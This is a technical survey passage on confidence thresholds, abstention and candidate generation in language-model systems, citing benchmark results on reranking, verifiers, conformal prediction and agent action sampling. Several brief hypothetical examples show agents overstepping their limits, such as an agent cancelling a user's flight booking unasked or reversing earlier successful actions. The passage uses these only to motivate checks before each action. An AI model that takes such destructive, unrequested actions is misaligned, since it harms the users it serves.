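The goal was for at least 76% of all cases to end with a correct verdict, from either the agent or the reviewer. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers get 90% of escalated cases right. They set each threshold on half of the cases, aiming five percentage points above the goal, and tested it on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its combined accuracy was at least 76%.

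| System | Accuracy without review | Cases escalated | Combined accuracy | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review because its confidence scores were worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. GLM-5.2 needed the least review, but its lower bound was too low to qualify. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence values, and none gave a usable threshold, so the system escalated every case.

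Comparing agents at a single target can mislead when one of them uses only a few distinct confidence values. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate without review, and Qwen's confidence was more informative. But Qwen escalated 61.9% of cases and MiniMax 33.9%, because Qwen's nearest available threshold was much stricter than the target required.

The combined accuracy also includes errors that no reviewer sees. Sonnet 5's system accepted 70.4% of verdicts, and about 16% of those were wrong.

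The 90% success rate for reviewers is an assumption, and cases that are difficult for agents may also be difficult for people. Chatrath and colleagues therefore calculated how accurate reviewers would have to be for each system to qualify. They would need to get about 68% of escalated cases right with Sonnet 5 and about 81% with GPT-5.4.

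## What a threshold cannot change in a set of generated answers

When Chatrath and colleagues moved the confidence threshold, they changed which verdicts went to the reviewer, but not the verdicts themselves, which the agents had already written. The same is true of any system that applies its threshold after generating answers. This limit matters more when the system generates several answers to each question, because they may all be wrong.

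### Why the candidates stay the same

Suppose a generator draws k candidates for an input x, and call the resulting set C. The probability of each possible C depends on the input, the model's weights, the prompt and the sampling settings. A reranker then picks one member of C, and the selection function releases the pick if its score is at least t. The threshold t enters only at this last step, so for every value of t

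P(C | x, t) = P(C | x)

Raising the threshold t from 0.5 to 0.8 makes the system answer less often, but the generator still produces the same candidates with the same probabilities.

A stricter threshold changes which candidate sets the released answers come from. If the score measures agreement, for example, a high threshold releases answers mainly from sets whose members agree, because the system abstains on the other inputs. The distribution of candidates for any single input does not change.

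The equation assumes that the generator is fixed, that its prompt does not mention t, and that it finishes sampling before the system compares the score with t.

A threshold doesn't change the set of answers it is applied to, but this matters little for a classifier. A classifier for ten kinds of animal scores all ten labels for every photograph, so unless the photograph shows something else, the right label is available and any error comes from ranking the labels badly. A language model that writes five possible opening dates for a bridge may not include the right one, and no reranker or selection function limited to those five dates can supply it.

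The correct answer can be missing from the generated candidates even when the list of possible answers is short. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on Video-Holmes, a set of questions about videos with six options each. For 78.8% of the questions, at least one of eight sampled answers was correct. For the other 21.2%, the correct option was listed in the question but did not appear in the candidate set.

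### The ceiling on accuracy

A system can release a correct answer only if the candidate set contains one. Correct released answers therefore make up at most a share pass@k of all inputs, and they can't exceed the coverage c. Dividing by c gives a limit on the accuracy of the released answers:

accuracy at coverage c ≤ min(1, pass@k / c)

If the reranker is also fixed, a correct candidate helps only when the reranker picks it. Let a be the share of inputs for which it picks a correct candidate. The limit becomes min(1, a/c), the perfect-ranking bound from the first section. It is at least as strict as the other limit, because a can't exceed pass@k.

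Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions. For 700 of them, at least one candidate answer is correct, and the reranker picks a correct one for 600. The system releases 650 answers.

| | Released | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pick | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Wrong pick | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Total | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

The selective risk is 80/650, or 12.3%. A perfect selection function would release all 600 correct picks first, but it would still need 50 wrong ones to reach the same coverage, for a risk of 7.7%. Only a better reranker could lower the risk further at 65% coverage. A perfect reranker would make 700 correct picks, more than the 650 needed. At 80% coverage, even a perfect reranker and a perfect selection function together would release 100 wrong answers out of 800, a risk of 12.5%.

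Users get at most 600 correct answers at any threshold. Only a threshold that releases every answer is sure to deliver all 600, and it also releases the 400 wrong picks. For the 300 questions without a correct candidate, the system can only release a wrong answer or no answer.

*Correct but Unselectable* (2026) expresses accuracy before any abstention as the share of questions with a correct candidate times the share of those on which the reranker picks one. Here that is 0.7 × 0.857 = 0.6. The system releases 570 of the 600 correct picks, or 0.95, so the share of all questions that end with a correct released answer is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. Of the three factors, moving the threshold changes only the 0.95.

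The product is exact only if the reranker must return one of the candidates. In *Selecting or Solving?*, a second model rewatched the video to choose among the eight answers, but sometimes it picked an option that none of them contained. One weak model did this in roughly 13% of cases. A model that does this has solved the question itself, which in effect adds a candidate.

### How far real systems fall below the ceiling

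A threshold can greatly reduce the error rate when most of the chosen answers are right. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had a language model write 96 solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. A reward model trained to judge whether each step was correct scored the solutions, and a reranker used the scores to choose one. The error rate was 14.1%, compared with 22.3% for a majority vote and 41.1% when the model wrote a single solution. They then set a threshold on the reward model's score for the chosen solution. Abstaining on 30% of the problems reduced the error rate on the rest to 2.7%, and abstaining on half reduced it to 1.5%.

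At these rates, the system picked a correct answer for about 1,133 of the 1,319 test problems. At 70% coverage, it released about 923 answers, of which 898 were correct. The threshold withheld about 161 wrong answers, which were most of the errors, and about 235 correct ones, a fifth of the correct picks. All of the increase in the number of correct answers came from generating and reranking.

*GRACE* (Picariello, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which four agents write Python code to answer a question about a table of data. A judge compares the results in pairs until two remain. A guardrail, which runs on the same language model as the agents and the judge, then accepts one of the remaining two or rejects the whole set. A rejection starts a new round, so 246 questions led to 263 decisions.

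| Candidate set | Correct answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Set rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one correct | 176 | 17 | 11 | 204 |
| None correct | – | 53 | 6 | 59 |

The system accepted 246 answers, and 70 of them (28.5%) were wrong. At most 204 could have been right, so any rule that accepted 246 answers from these sets would have been wrong on at least 17.1%. The system usually found a correct candidate when one existed. But the guardrail rejected only 10.2% of the sets that had none, even though abstaining was the only way to avoid an error on them.

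Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is correct, but the selected answers may not improve. On Video-Holmes, increasing the number of samples from eight to 16 raised the share of questions with a correct candidate from 78.8% to 82.5%, while majority-vote accuracy only went from 58.9% to 59.0%. The best second model reached 62.0% with eight samples, but its lead over voting was no longer significant when scoring credited only answers from the candidate set.

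A larger set of candidates can even make the choices less accurate. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how well a small language model chooses the next element to use on a web page in *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?*. Increasing the number of candidate elements from 16 to 64 raised the number of steps with a correct one available from 935 to 1,127 out of 1,312, but the highest accuracy any method achieved across all steps fell from 18.8% to 14.1%.

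### Sets with no correct answer, one, or several

*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) sorted sets of candidate solutions by how many had correct answers, to see what happens when all of them are wrong. Each set held four solutions by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to a problem from one of two 2025 mathematics competitions. The study compared five ways of producing a final answer. In three, the same model wrote a new solution after reading the four candidates, only their final answers, or only the problem. The other two chose among the existing answers, by vote or with perfect knowledge of which were correct.

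| Method | None correct | One correct | Two or more correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| New solution after reading the candidates | 15.5% | 67.2% | 88.7% |
| New solution after reading only their answers | 18.6% | 53.9% | 71.0% |
| New solution from the problem alone | 27.7% | 43.0% | 59.7% |
| Vote for the most common answer | 0% | 15.6% | 96.0% |
| Perfect choice among the four | 0% | 100% | 100% |

When no candidate was correct, even perfect selection scored zero. A threshold applied after selection could withhold the wrong answer but not replace it. The three methods that wrote a new solution did better because they could produce an answer that was not among the candidates.

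Reading the wrong candidates made the model's new solutions less accurate than starting from the problem alone. On one of the two competitions, 84.5% of its wrong answers after reading the candidates matched a candidate's answer, compared with 37.1% that matched by coincidence when it had not read them. Copying may not fully explain the drop in accuracy, because reading solutions to unrelated problems also lowered accuracy, by 16.4 percentage points. Some of the drop may come from the prompt being long and distracting.

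When two or more candidates were correct, the order reversed, and a simple vote did at least as well as any new solution. The difference between the vote and the best new solution was not statistically significant, and the benefit of reading the candidates when exactly one was correct wasn't either. The study used one small model and 60 problems. Farmanfarmaian chose how many sets of each kind to build, so the results don't show how often a real system would face each kind.

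### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Many systems check each candidate and release one that passes. The checker, or verifier, might be a set of software tests, a reward model or another language model acting as a judge. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived an exact formula for how often such a system succeeds. Let p be the chance that a candidate is correct, u the chance that the verifier accepts a correct candidate, and v the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the system releases a random accepted candidate, and abstains when the verifier accepts none, it gives a correct answer with probability

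[pu / s] · [1 − (1 − s)ᵏ], where s = pu + (1 − p)v

The first bracket is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the k candidates, which is the system's coverage. For example, let p be 20%, u 90% and v 10%.

| Candidates | Pass@k | Coverage | Correct answers released | Accuracy on released answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
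| 1 | 20% | 26% | 18% | 69.2% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 95.1% | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 69.2% | 69.2% |

With 100 candidates, at least one is almost certain to be correct, yet 31% of the released answers are wrong. Sampling more candidates makes the system answer more questions like this one but doesn't make the released answers more accurate.

Accepted candidates are more often wrong on harder questions. If p is only 2%, about 84% of accepted candidates are wrong, because wrong candidates far outnumber correct ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves that the share of false acceptances rises with the number of samples the system needs before one passes. If a verifier accepts every correct candidate and 1% of wrong ones, the share of accepted candidates that are wrong rises from about 1% when half of the candidates for a question pass to about 50% when only one in 50 passes. Human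 experts who rechecked accepted answers also found more false acceptances on questions that had needed more attempts.

In these systems, the threshold is the verifier's standard for accepting a candidate. A stricter standard lowers both u and v. It can also change which candidate the system picks, and therefore a, the share of correct picks, which was fixed in the 1,000-question example. The candidates and the pass@k ceiling stay the same. If there is only one candidate, the standard cannot add correct answers and may remove some. Iyengar found that a verifier threshold of 0.5 reduced the share of programming issues fixed from 32.5% to 25.1% when software agents made a single attempt at each issue.

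Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Replacing a single call with a majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and nine calls with 64 candidates raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points.

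A better generator can also make a fixed verifier less reliable. In a comparison of 17 older models that wrote short programs, a more extensive set of tests identified the wrong programs. The basic tests had accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weak Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. For reward models, resetting the threshold for each generator removed this effect, so an engineer who changes the generator should measure the verifier again.

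### Why the winner's score is too high

Picking the highest-scoring candidate creates another problem for the threshold. Each score reflects both quality and noise, and the highest of several scores tends to belong to a candidate whose score was raised by noise. This effect, which statisticians call the winner's curse, makes the winner's score too high on average, even if every candidate's score is right on average.

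Suppose all the candidates are equally good and the noise in their scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of four scores is then too high by about 0.10 on average, and the best of 16 by about 0.18. If the candidates really differ in quality, some of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the general size as

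overstatement = (1 − h) · σ · κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, h is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ depends on the number of candidates (1.03 for four, 1.77 for 16). If quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 0.1, then h is 0.5, σ is 0.14, and the best of 16 is overstated by about 0.12.

Hu and Tang tested a version of this formula on language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the system scored four rewrites on a small set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current instructions. For changes accepted in the first round, the score overstated the true gain by 9.1 percentage points with 16 questions and by 0.1 points with 256. The formula, adjusted for acceptance, predicted overstatements of 9.0 and 1.3 points. The predicted and measured averages agreed well, but predictions for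 individual tasks were off by several points.

That adjustment is needed because an acceptance threshold adds its own bias, even with a single candidate. Suppose a rewrite is really 5 points worse than the current instructions, and the noise in the measured difference has a standard deviation of 5 points. The system accepts the rewrite only if the noise exceeds 5 points, and in those cases the noise averages about 7.6 points. When the system accepts the rewrite, it therefore appears to be 2.6 points better on average.

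Agreement among samples has the same flaw. *Selection Is Not Learning* (Yang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) studied two systems, Agent0 and R-Zero, that choose a target answer by its support among a model's responses. When the researchers drew new responses, support for the chosen answers fell by 8.6 percentage points in Agent0 and 4.1 in R-Zero. Support for answers fixed in advance changed by 0.2 points or less. In the bridge example, "1931" got three of five votes. Over many such questions, the chosen answer would probably get a smaller share, on average, of five new responses.

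Scores can also be too high before any answer is picked. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) examined 23,391 answers that language models proposed in group discussions. The models' stated confidence averaged 79%, but only 52% of the answers were correct. A confidence threshold of 0.7 kept 75% of the answers, and 59% of those were correct. After recalibration on other data, the same threshold kept 14%, and 91% of those were correct. Recalibration mostly changed what a score of 0.7 meant and left the candidates unchanged.

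An engineer can still set a valid threshold. The error bounds described earlier are based on the number of mistakes among released answers, so they don't need accurate scores. But the engineer has to calibrate on the reranker's picks, with the same number of candidates as the deployed system. A threshold calibrated on single answers, or on the best of four, can be too lenient for the best of 16. Another option is to score the reranker's pick again with new evidence. Yang and colleagues show that reusing the original scores multiplies the bound on false acceptances by the number of candidates, while a fresh score avoids that factor.

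### Costs and actions that come before the decision

The system uses time and computing power to generate candidates before the selection function runs, even for inputs whose answers it then withholds. *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (2026) studied models that turn compiled programs back into source code. Each candidate took 0.126 seconds to generate, so a set of 100 took about 12.6 seconds. If a system released half of its answers, it would need about 25 seconds of generation for each released program. Raising the threshold increases this figure because the system releases fewer answers for the same amount of generation.

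Running the candidates in parallel reduces the wait but not the computation. Picariello and colleagues found that four agents took about as long as one but used far more tokens. Four agents were also not clearly more accurate than two once the system allowed retries.

The threshold also can't undo actions an agent takes while working. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a better flight, and the agent cancels the existing booking before it starts looking. The system may then withhold the final result as unreliable, but the booking will still be cancelled.

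Preventing this requires a check before each action. *TwinCheck* (Dai and Huang, 2026) checks the agent's next step for warning signs, such as reversing an earlier successful action when the user didn't ask for it. If it finds one, it builds an alternative and substitutes it only if a judge strongly prefers it, whichever action the judge sees first. On 159 simulated tasks, this raised the success rate from 45.3% to 58.5% without causing any previously successful task to fail. The evidence is narrow, however, because all 37 rescues in the full set of 320 tasks came from removing the same kind of unrequested reversal in a vehicle-control task.

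### If training uses the abstention rule

One objection to the invariance argument is that abstention can influence training. SelectiveNet's coverage target changes the network's weights and therefore its answers. Similarly, a generator trained with a reward for abstaining instead of guessing will write different answers, and a different reward may produce yet another set.

The objection holds for training, because changing a training target produces a new generator. Moving a threshold on a fixed generator's finished answers is a different operation, and it does not change the candidates.

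Terven and colleagues compared two systems that use a confidence threshold differently. For selective answering, they asked the model for its best short answer without mentioning the threshold, so the candidates were identical at every threshold. For the models trained to abstain, they put the threshold in the prompt. Because the threshold was part of the input, changing it could change the output, and the same model could answer a question at 0.65 and write "IDK" at 0.85.

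Training can improve the candidates. Uesato and colleagues used a reward model to train their generator further, which reduced the error rate of a single solution from 41.1% to 31.2%. With 96 solutions and a reranker, the same training reduced the error rate only from 14.8% to 12.7%, probably because the reranker could already find a correct solution to many of the problems the training helped with.

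### When withholding is enough

If the only harm comes from wrong answers that reach a user, it doesn't matter that a system has no correct candidate for a question, as long as it doesn't answer. The ceiling is 100% whenever coverage is no higher than a, so in the example of 1,000 questions, a perfect selection function could release 600 answers without an error. With real scores, Uesato and colleagues' system reduced its error rate to 1.5% by answering only half of the problems. An engineer who mainly has to keep errors rare can accept the lost answers.

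The selection function still has to detect the sets with no correct answer. The guardrail in *GRACE* detected about one in ten of them. Abstaining must also be harmless, which it isn't when the system leaves something dangerous in place.

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an example with agents that edit their own programs. Each candidate set held the current program and two proposed edits. In 25 of 432 sets, none of the three passed all the tests. Rejecting both edits left an unsafe program running in 14 of those sets and an otherwise incorrect one in the other 11, while returning to the original program gave a correct program every time. The 14 unsafe cases came from only three series of edits, so they aren't independent. Withholding the edits was enough only when the system had a safe default from outside the candidate set.

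### When a rejection starts another round

The invariance equation fails if the system samples again after a rejection. A stricter threshold then leads to more rejections and more candidates, so the final candidate set depends on t. The ceiling also rises, because k now counts the candidates from every round. Selection can also reduce sampling. In Iyengar's simulations, systems that stopped sampling as soon as the verifier accepted a candidate matched the success rate of a fixed plan while using 5% to 25% less of the budget.

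If each round uses the same generator and prompt, the threshold affects only how many candidates the system draws, and each new candidate has the same chance of being correct as before. Picariello and colleagues add the guardrail's criticism to the next prompt, which can change the candidates. Almost half of their questions with a rejected set eventually got a correct answer, but the sample was small, and recovery was more common when the rejected set had already contained a correct candidate.

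Another round of attempts helps most on questions where the first round was unlucky. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older model, solved competition problems on an average of 27% of its attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them, but the actual figure was 61% because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Farmanfarmaian's results show the same pattern. When all four candidates for a problem from one competition were wrong, a new attempt succeeded 52.8% of the time if the model had solved the problem at least once in 24 earlier samples, and never if it hadn't.

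The system also has to reject the first set before it can try another round. In *GRACE*, the guardrail accepted a wrong answer from 53 of the 59 sets with no correct candidate, so those questions had no further round.

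## Methods that change the candidates

An engineer who needs different candidates has to intervene before the final release decision. The latest point is after an answer is complete, when the system can discard it and draw another. The engineer can also intervene earlier, during training or while the model is writing, after each reasoning step, action or token. Late methods work with almost any model but waste the compute used to generate each discarded answer. Early methods waste less text, but they need a way to judge unfinished work, or access to the model's token probabilities or weights.

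### Resampling until an answer passes

The simplest method draws an answer, applies the selection function, and draws again after a rejection. For a given input, let p(y) be the generator's probability of writing answer y, and A(y) the probability that the selection function accepts it. A single draw produces y and passes with probability p(y) · A(y). Adding this up over all answers gives Z, the chance that a draw passes. The system releases the first answer that passes, so the released answers have the distribution

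q(y) = p(y) · A(y) / Z, where Z = Σ p(y) · A(y)

and the system needs 1/Z draws on average. Suppose 5% of draws are good, and the selection function accepts 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones.

| | Share of draws | Acceptance rate | Drawn and accepted | Share of released answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 5% | 90% | 4.5% | 32% |
| Bad | 95% | 10% | 9.5% | 68% |
| Total | 100% | – | 14% | 100% |

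Resampling raises the share of good answers from 5% to 32%, but each released answer takes about seven draws (1/0.14). It doesn't improve the generator, so each new draw still has a 95% chance of being bad.

The selection function accepts good answers at 9 times the rate it accepts bad ones, so it raises the odds of a good answer from 1:19 to 9:19. For 90% of released answers to be good, it would have to multiply the odds by 171. It could then accept only about one bad answer in 190, and the system would need about 20 draws to release one answer.

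Resampling can only reweight answers that the generator already writes. If p(y) is zero, so is q(y), however good the answer would have been.

Without a limit on the number of draws, the system also never abstains. If the generator has no good answer to a question, the system keeps drawing until it accepts a bad one, which takes ten draws on average in this example. With a cap of ten draws per question, it would abstain on about 35% of these questions.

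*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) adds a guarantee to this kind of conditional sampling. Its method scores each claim in an answer and samples answers conditional on the scores passing a threshold τ. If the scores are calibrated, a released answer has at most a 1 − τ chance of containing a wrong claim. Scores are calibrated if each claim's score equals its chance of being right, given the earlier scores and that the earlier claims are right. The selection function in the table would not be calibrated if it treated an accepted answer as 90% likely to be good, because the true chance is 32%.

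### Conformal language modeling

A system can also keep several answers and return them as a set. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, add draws to a set until it probably contains an acceptable answer. Three thresholds control the process:

1. Discard the new answer if its estimated quality is too low. In the experiments, the estimate was the model's own probability for the answer, adjusted for length.
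2. Discard it if it is too similar to an answer already in the set.
3. Otherwise add it, and stop if confidence in the whole set is high enough. The confidence can be the quality of the best member, the sum of all members' qualities, or just a count.

The process also stops when it reaches its sampling budget, which was 20 draws in the experiments.

To choose the thresholds, the engineer runs many combinations on labelled prompts and counts how often each produces a set with no acceptable answer. A binomial calculation like SGR's, corrected for the number of combinations tested, identifies the combinations whose true failure rate is below a limit ε. From these, the engineer picks one that gives small sets and wastes few draws. With probability at least 1 − δ over the labelled prompts, a new set contains an acceptable answer with probability at least 1 − ε. Conformal risk control limits only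 the failure rate averaged over possible calibration samples. If no combination qualifies, the method returns "null".

The guarantee is that the set contains at least one good answer, not that every answer in it is good. If a generator is right on 5% of draws, 20 draws include at least one good answer 64% of the time, but on average 19 of the 20 are bad. If the quality threshold keeps 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, the average set shrinks from 20 answers to 2.8, and the chance that it contains a good one falls only to 60%. About two thirds of the remaining answers are still bad, and the user has to work out which. A 90% chance of including a good answer on such questions would take 45 draws even with no discarding, so a system limited to 20 draws could not guarantee it.

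Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and TriviaQA. The average failure rate never exceeded its limit. On TriviaQA, stopping rules based on the model's probabilities produced sets that were, on average, less than half the size of those produced by drawing a fixed number of answers. For longer texts, the method also uses a separate threshold to select individual sentences, and guarantees that the selected sentences are probably all correct. A doctor could rely on "The lungs are clear" even if the rest of a generated report is doubtful.

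### When no draw is acceptable

Later work concentrates on questions for which the model never writes an acceptable answer within its budget. These set a floor on the failure rate that any such method can promise, as the pass@k ceiling does for accuracy. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, estimate the floor from labelled questions. If 150 of 999 questions have no acceptable answer among their draws, the lowest limit that the method can guarantee is (150 + 1)/1,000, or 15.1%. (Their formula for the floor leaves out the extra 1, which stands for the new question, but their calibration rule requires it.)

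The experiments covered five models and six datasets, with 20 draws per question. Sets generally missed targets below the floor and met those above it. Each additional draw lowered the floor by less than the one before.

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, avoid the floor by allowing the set to include a label meaning "everything else". A set with this label counts as containing the right answer even if the model never generated that answer. Any target can then be met, but the label gives the user little more information than an abstention would, so the method is designed to use it rarely.

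The method decides when the label is necessary by estimating the probability of the answers it hasn't seen. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of answers that appeared exactly once, divided by the number of draws. In the bridge example, the five draws were 1931, 1932, 1931, 1937 and 1931. Two years, 1932 and 1937, appeared once, so the estimate is 2/5, or 40%. A related estimate, based on answers that appeared exactly twice, predicts how much another draw would help, and the method stops sampling when the predicted benefit is too small. Questions that keep producing new answers therefore get more of the available draws.

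On 300 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, with a target of 95%, the "everything else" label appeared in 16% of sets. Noorani and colleagues also added the label to conformal language modeling, where it appeared in 70% of sets when both methods had the same average number of draws. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for models that work over several turns, with "Can't Answer" as the extra label for cases where no turn has produced the right answer.

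A classifier can also screen questions before any answers are generated. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, trains a small one to predict from the question alone whether the right answer will appear among the draws. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the sets contained the right answer for 74% of the questions the classifier picked, compared with 65% overall. If the classifier is wrong about 20% of the questions it picks, and the right answer is missing from their draws, no threshold can produce sets that contain the right answer for more than 80% of the picked questions.

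### New candidates from a verifier's criticism

A verifier often identifies why a candidate is wrong, but a reranker uses only the score. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) introduces Verify–Repair–Reselect, which feeds the criticism back to the generator. It starts with five candidates for a programming problem or three for a reasoning problem. The model that wrote them also checks each one against a list of criteria and picks a winner. If all the scores are low or too many checks are inconclusive, the model writes three more candidates: repaired versions of the winner and the runner-up, and a solution that takes a new approach. The system removes duplicates and programs that fail the public tests, then chooses among the original winner and the new candidates.

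The comparison method ranked the same initial candidates and wrote no new ones. The table shows the results on 1,055 programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

| | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with no correct initial candidate | 117 | 215 |
| Of these, solved with new candidates | 18 | 7 |
| Correct answers, ranking only | 924 | 829 |
| Correct answers, Verify–Repair–Reselect | 938 | 839 |
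| Correct answers, perfect choice among initial candidates | 938 | 840 |

Ranking alone could not have solved any of the 25 problems in the second row. But the system also gave wrong answers to 18 problems with Gemma, and eight with Qwen, even though the initial candidates included a correct one. These mistakes offset the recoveries, so the totals are about what a perfect choice among the initial candidates would give. New candidates make more problems solvable, but they don't make the final choice reliable.

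Across 16 combinations of two models and eight benchmarks, the method did better than ranking alone in nine, tied in four and did worse in three. The largest gain, 4 percentage points on graduate-level science questions, is about eight questions, and the experiments don't establish that the differences are statistically significant. Some of the recoveries may come just from having three more attempts, since a fresh start sometimes beat a revision in Farmanfarmaian's experiments when every candidate was wrong.

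On LiveCodeBench with Gemma, checking and repairing took 109 seconds per problem, almost three times as long as writing the initial candidates. The ranking-only method took 156 seconds, though the two methods ran under different conditions.

### Rejecting single reasoning steps

A long solution can fail because of one bad step, and resampling the whole solution throws away the good steps too. Suppose a solution has five steps, each with an 80% chance of being sound, and a perfect judge is available. A complete solution is sound 33% of the time, so resampling whole solutions takes about three attempts on average, or 15 steps. Resampling each bad step as it appears takes an average of 1.25 attempts per step, or about six steps. The resampling formula applies to each step separately, with p(y) as the probability of the next step given the steps already accepted.

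Real judges have to assess a step before the outcome is known. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, define a partial solution's recoverability as the chance that the model will reach the right answer from there, and estimate it by letting the model finish the solution many times. In one solution, recoverability fell from 89% to 19%, yet no single step caused a drop large enough to distinguish from sampling noise. Detecting a typical drop in that solution would have taken about 1,600 completions from the point before the step and as many from the point after it.

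Xiong and colleagues therefore compare recoverability at each step with its value at the start of the problem. They label steps as acceptable until recoverability has clearly fallen by a set fraction of that starting value, and label the step where this happens as bad. They leave later steps unlabelled, because an earlier mistake may have caused their low recoverability. When they labelled those later steps as bad too, accuracy with Qwen3-14B dropped from 64.6% to 57.1%.

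These labels train a gate, a small add-on to the same model. The gate also learns to compare alternative next steps for the same partial solution. The generator's weights stay fixed. The gate accepts each step or rejects it and triggers another attempt, with at most eight attempts per step and 12 rejections per problem. If the gate rejects all eight attempts, the system keeps the one with the highest score.

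The table shows average accuracy on five sets of competition mathematics problems. The figures in brackets show the amount of text generated, relative to a single solution.

| Model | One solution | Random rejection of steps | Trained gate | Vote over eight solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54.5% | 54.5% (1.14×) | 64.6% (1.21×) | 62.4% (8.11×) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.1% | 20.9% (1.26×) | 30.5% (1.40×) | 30.2% (8.06×) |
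| gpt-oss-20b | 56.7% | 60.3% (1.14×) | 66.8% (1.28×) | 70.6% (7.34×) |

The trained gate raised accuracy by 5.4 to 10.1 percentage points while generating 21% to 40% more text. Random rejection helped only gpt-oss-20b, so most of the benefit comes from choosing the right steps to reject. For two of the models, the gate did slightly better than a vote over eight solutions, with less than a fifth as much text.

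The method guarantees nothing about the final answer. It can't supply a step that the model never writes, and once the system has used up its rejections, it accepts every remaining step.

### Sampling actions only where an agent tends to fail

For an agent that operates a computer, a step is an action such as a click, and the system has to choose the action before it takes effect. In *CANDID*, Lee and Choi (2026) studied agents whose models are small enough to run on local hardware. These agents mostly failed by repeating the same action in a loop or by declaring a task finished when it wasn't.

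CANDID samples four more actions when the agent appears to be in a loop or declares the task finished, and otherwise leaves the agent alone. In a suspected loop, the system discards actions that would continue the loop, and the agent picks from the rest. In one example, an agent kept pasting from an empty clipboard, while another sampled action typed the web address directly. When the agent declares the task finished, the system stops only if all the extra samples agree.

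On 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, CANDID raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL-30B from 35.3% to 38.8%, but tasks took 10% longer on average. Across three models and two step limits, success rates rose by 2.0 to 4.5 percentage points.

When the system sampled several actions at every step, the success rate fell to 23.5%, and the number of tasks that reached the 50-step limit rose from 135 to 239, compared with 117 for CANDID. Written warnings also helped these small models less, raising the success rate only to 37.0%. After a warning about its loop, an agent repeated exactly the same action 61.5% of the time.

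Requiring unanimous agreement can also make the agent continue after it has finished a task. Suppose a task is finished and each extra sample has a 90% chance of recognising this. If the samples are independent, all four agree only 66% of the time, so the agent carries on in about a third of cases. With OpenCUA-7B and a 100-step limit, the rule reduced the number of tasks wrongly declared finished from 241 to 172, but the number that ran out of steps rose from 19 to 65. The success rate still improved from 26.1% to 30.6%, compared with 27.2% for a majority vote.

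CANDID has no check for harmful actions. An agent that cancels the wrong booking on its first attempt isn't in a loop and hasn't declared the task finished, so CANDID doesn't intervene.

### Constrained decoding

Before the model picks each token, constrained decoding sets the probability of every token that would break a rule to zero and rescales the others to sum to 1. The rule might require valid computer code or an answer from a fixed list. Every completed answer is guaranteed to follow the rule, so the system never has to discard one for breaking it. The method needs access to the model's token probabilities, and it doesn't guarantee that an allowed answer is true. If the answer must come from a list that doesn't include "I don't know", the model cannot abstain.

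Blocking tokens can unintentionally change the relative probabilities of the allowed answers. Suppose a form accepts only "New Delhi" or "Mumbai". The model starts its answer with "New" 90% of the time and with "Mumbai" 10% of the time. After "New", it writes "York" 90% of the time and "Delhi" 10% of the time. Its probability is therefore 0.09 for "New Delhi" and 0.10 for "Mumbai". Resampling whole answers until one is allowed would give "New Delhi" 47% of the time. Constrained decoding allows "New", because it could lead to "New Delhi", and then blocks "York". It therefore gives "New Delhi" 90% of the time, although the model assigns "Mumbai" a slightly higher probability.

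The remedy is to look ahead. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) describes a sampler that weights each possible next token by

(model's probability of the token) × (estimated value of the text so far, including the token)

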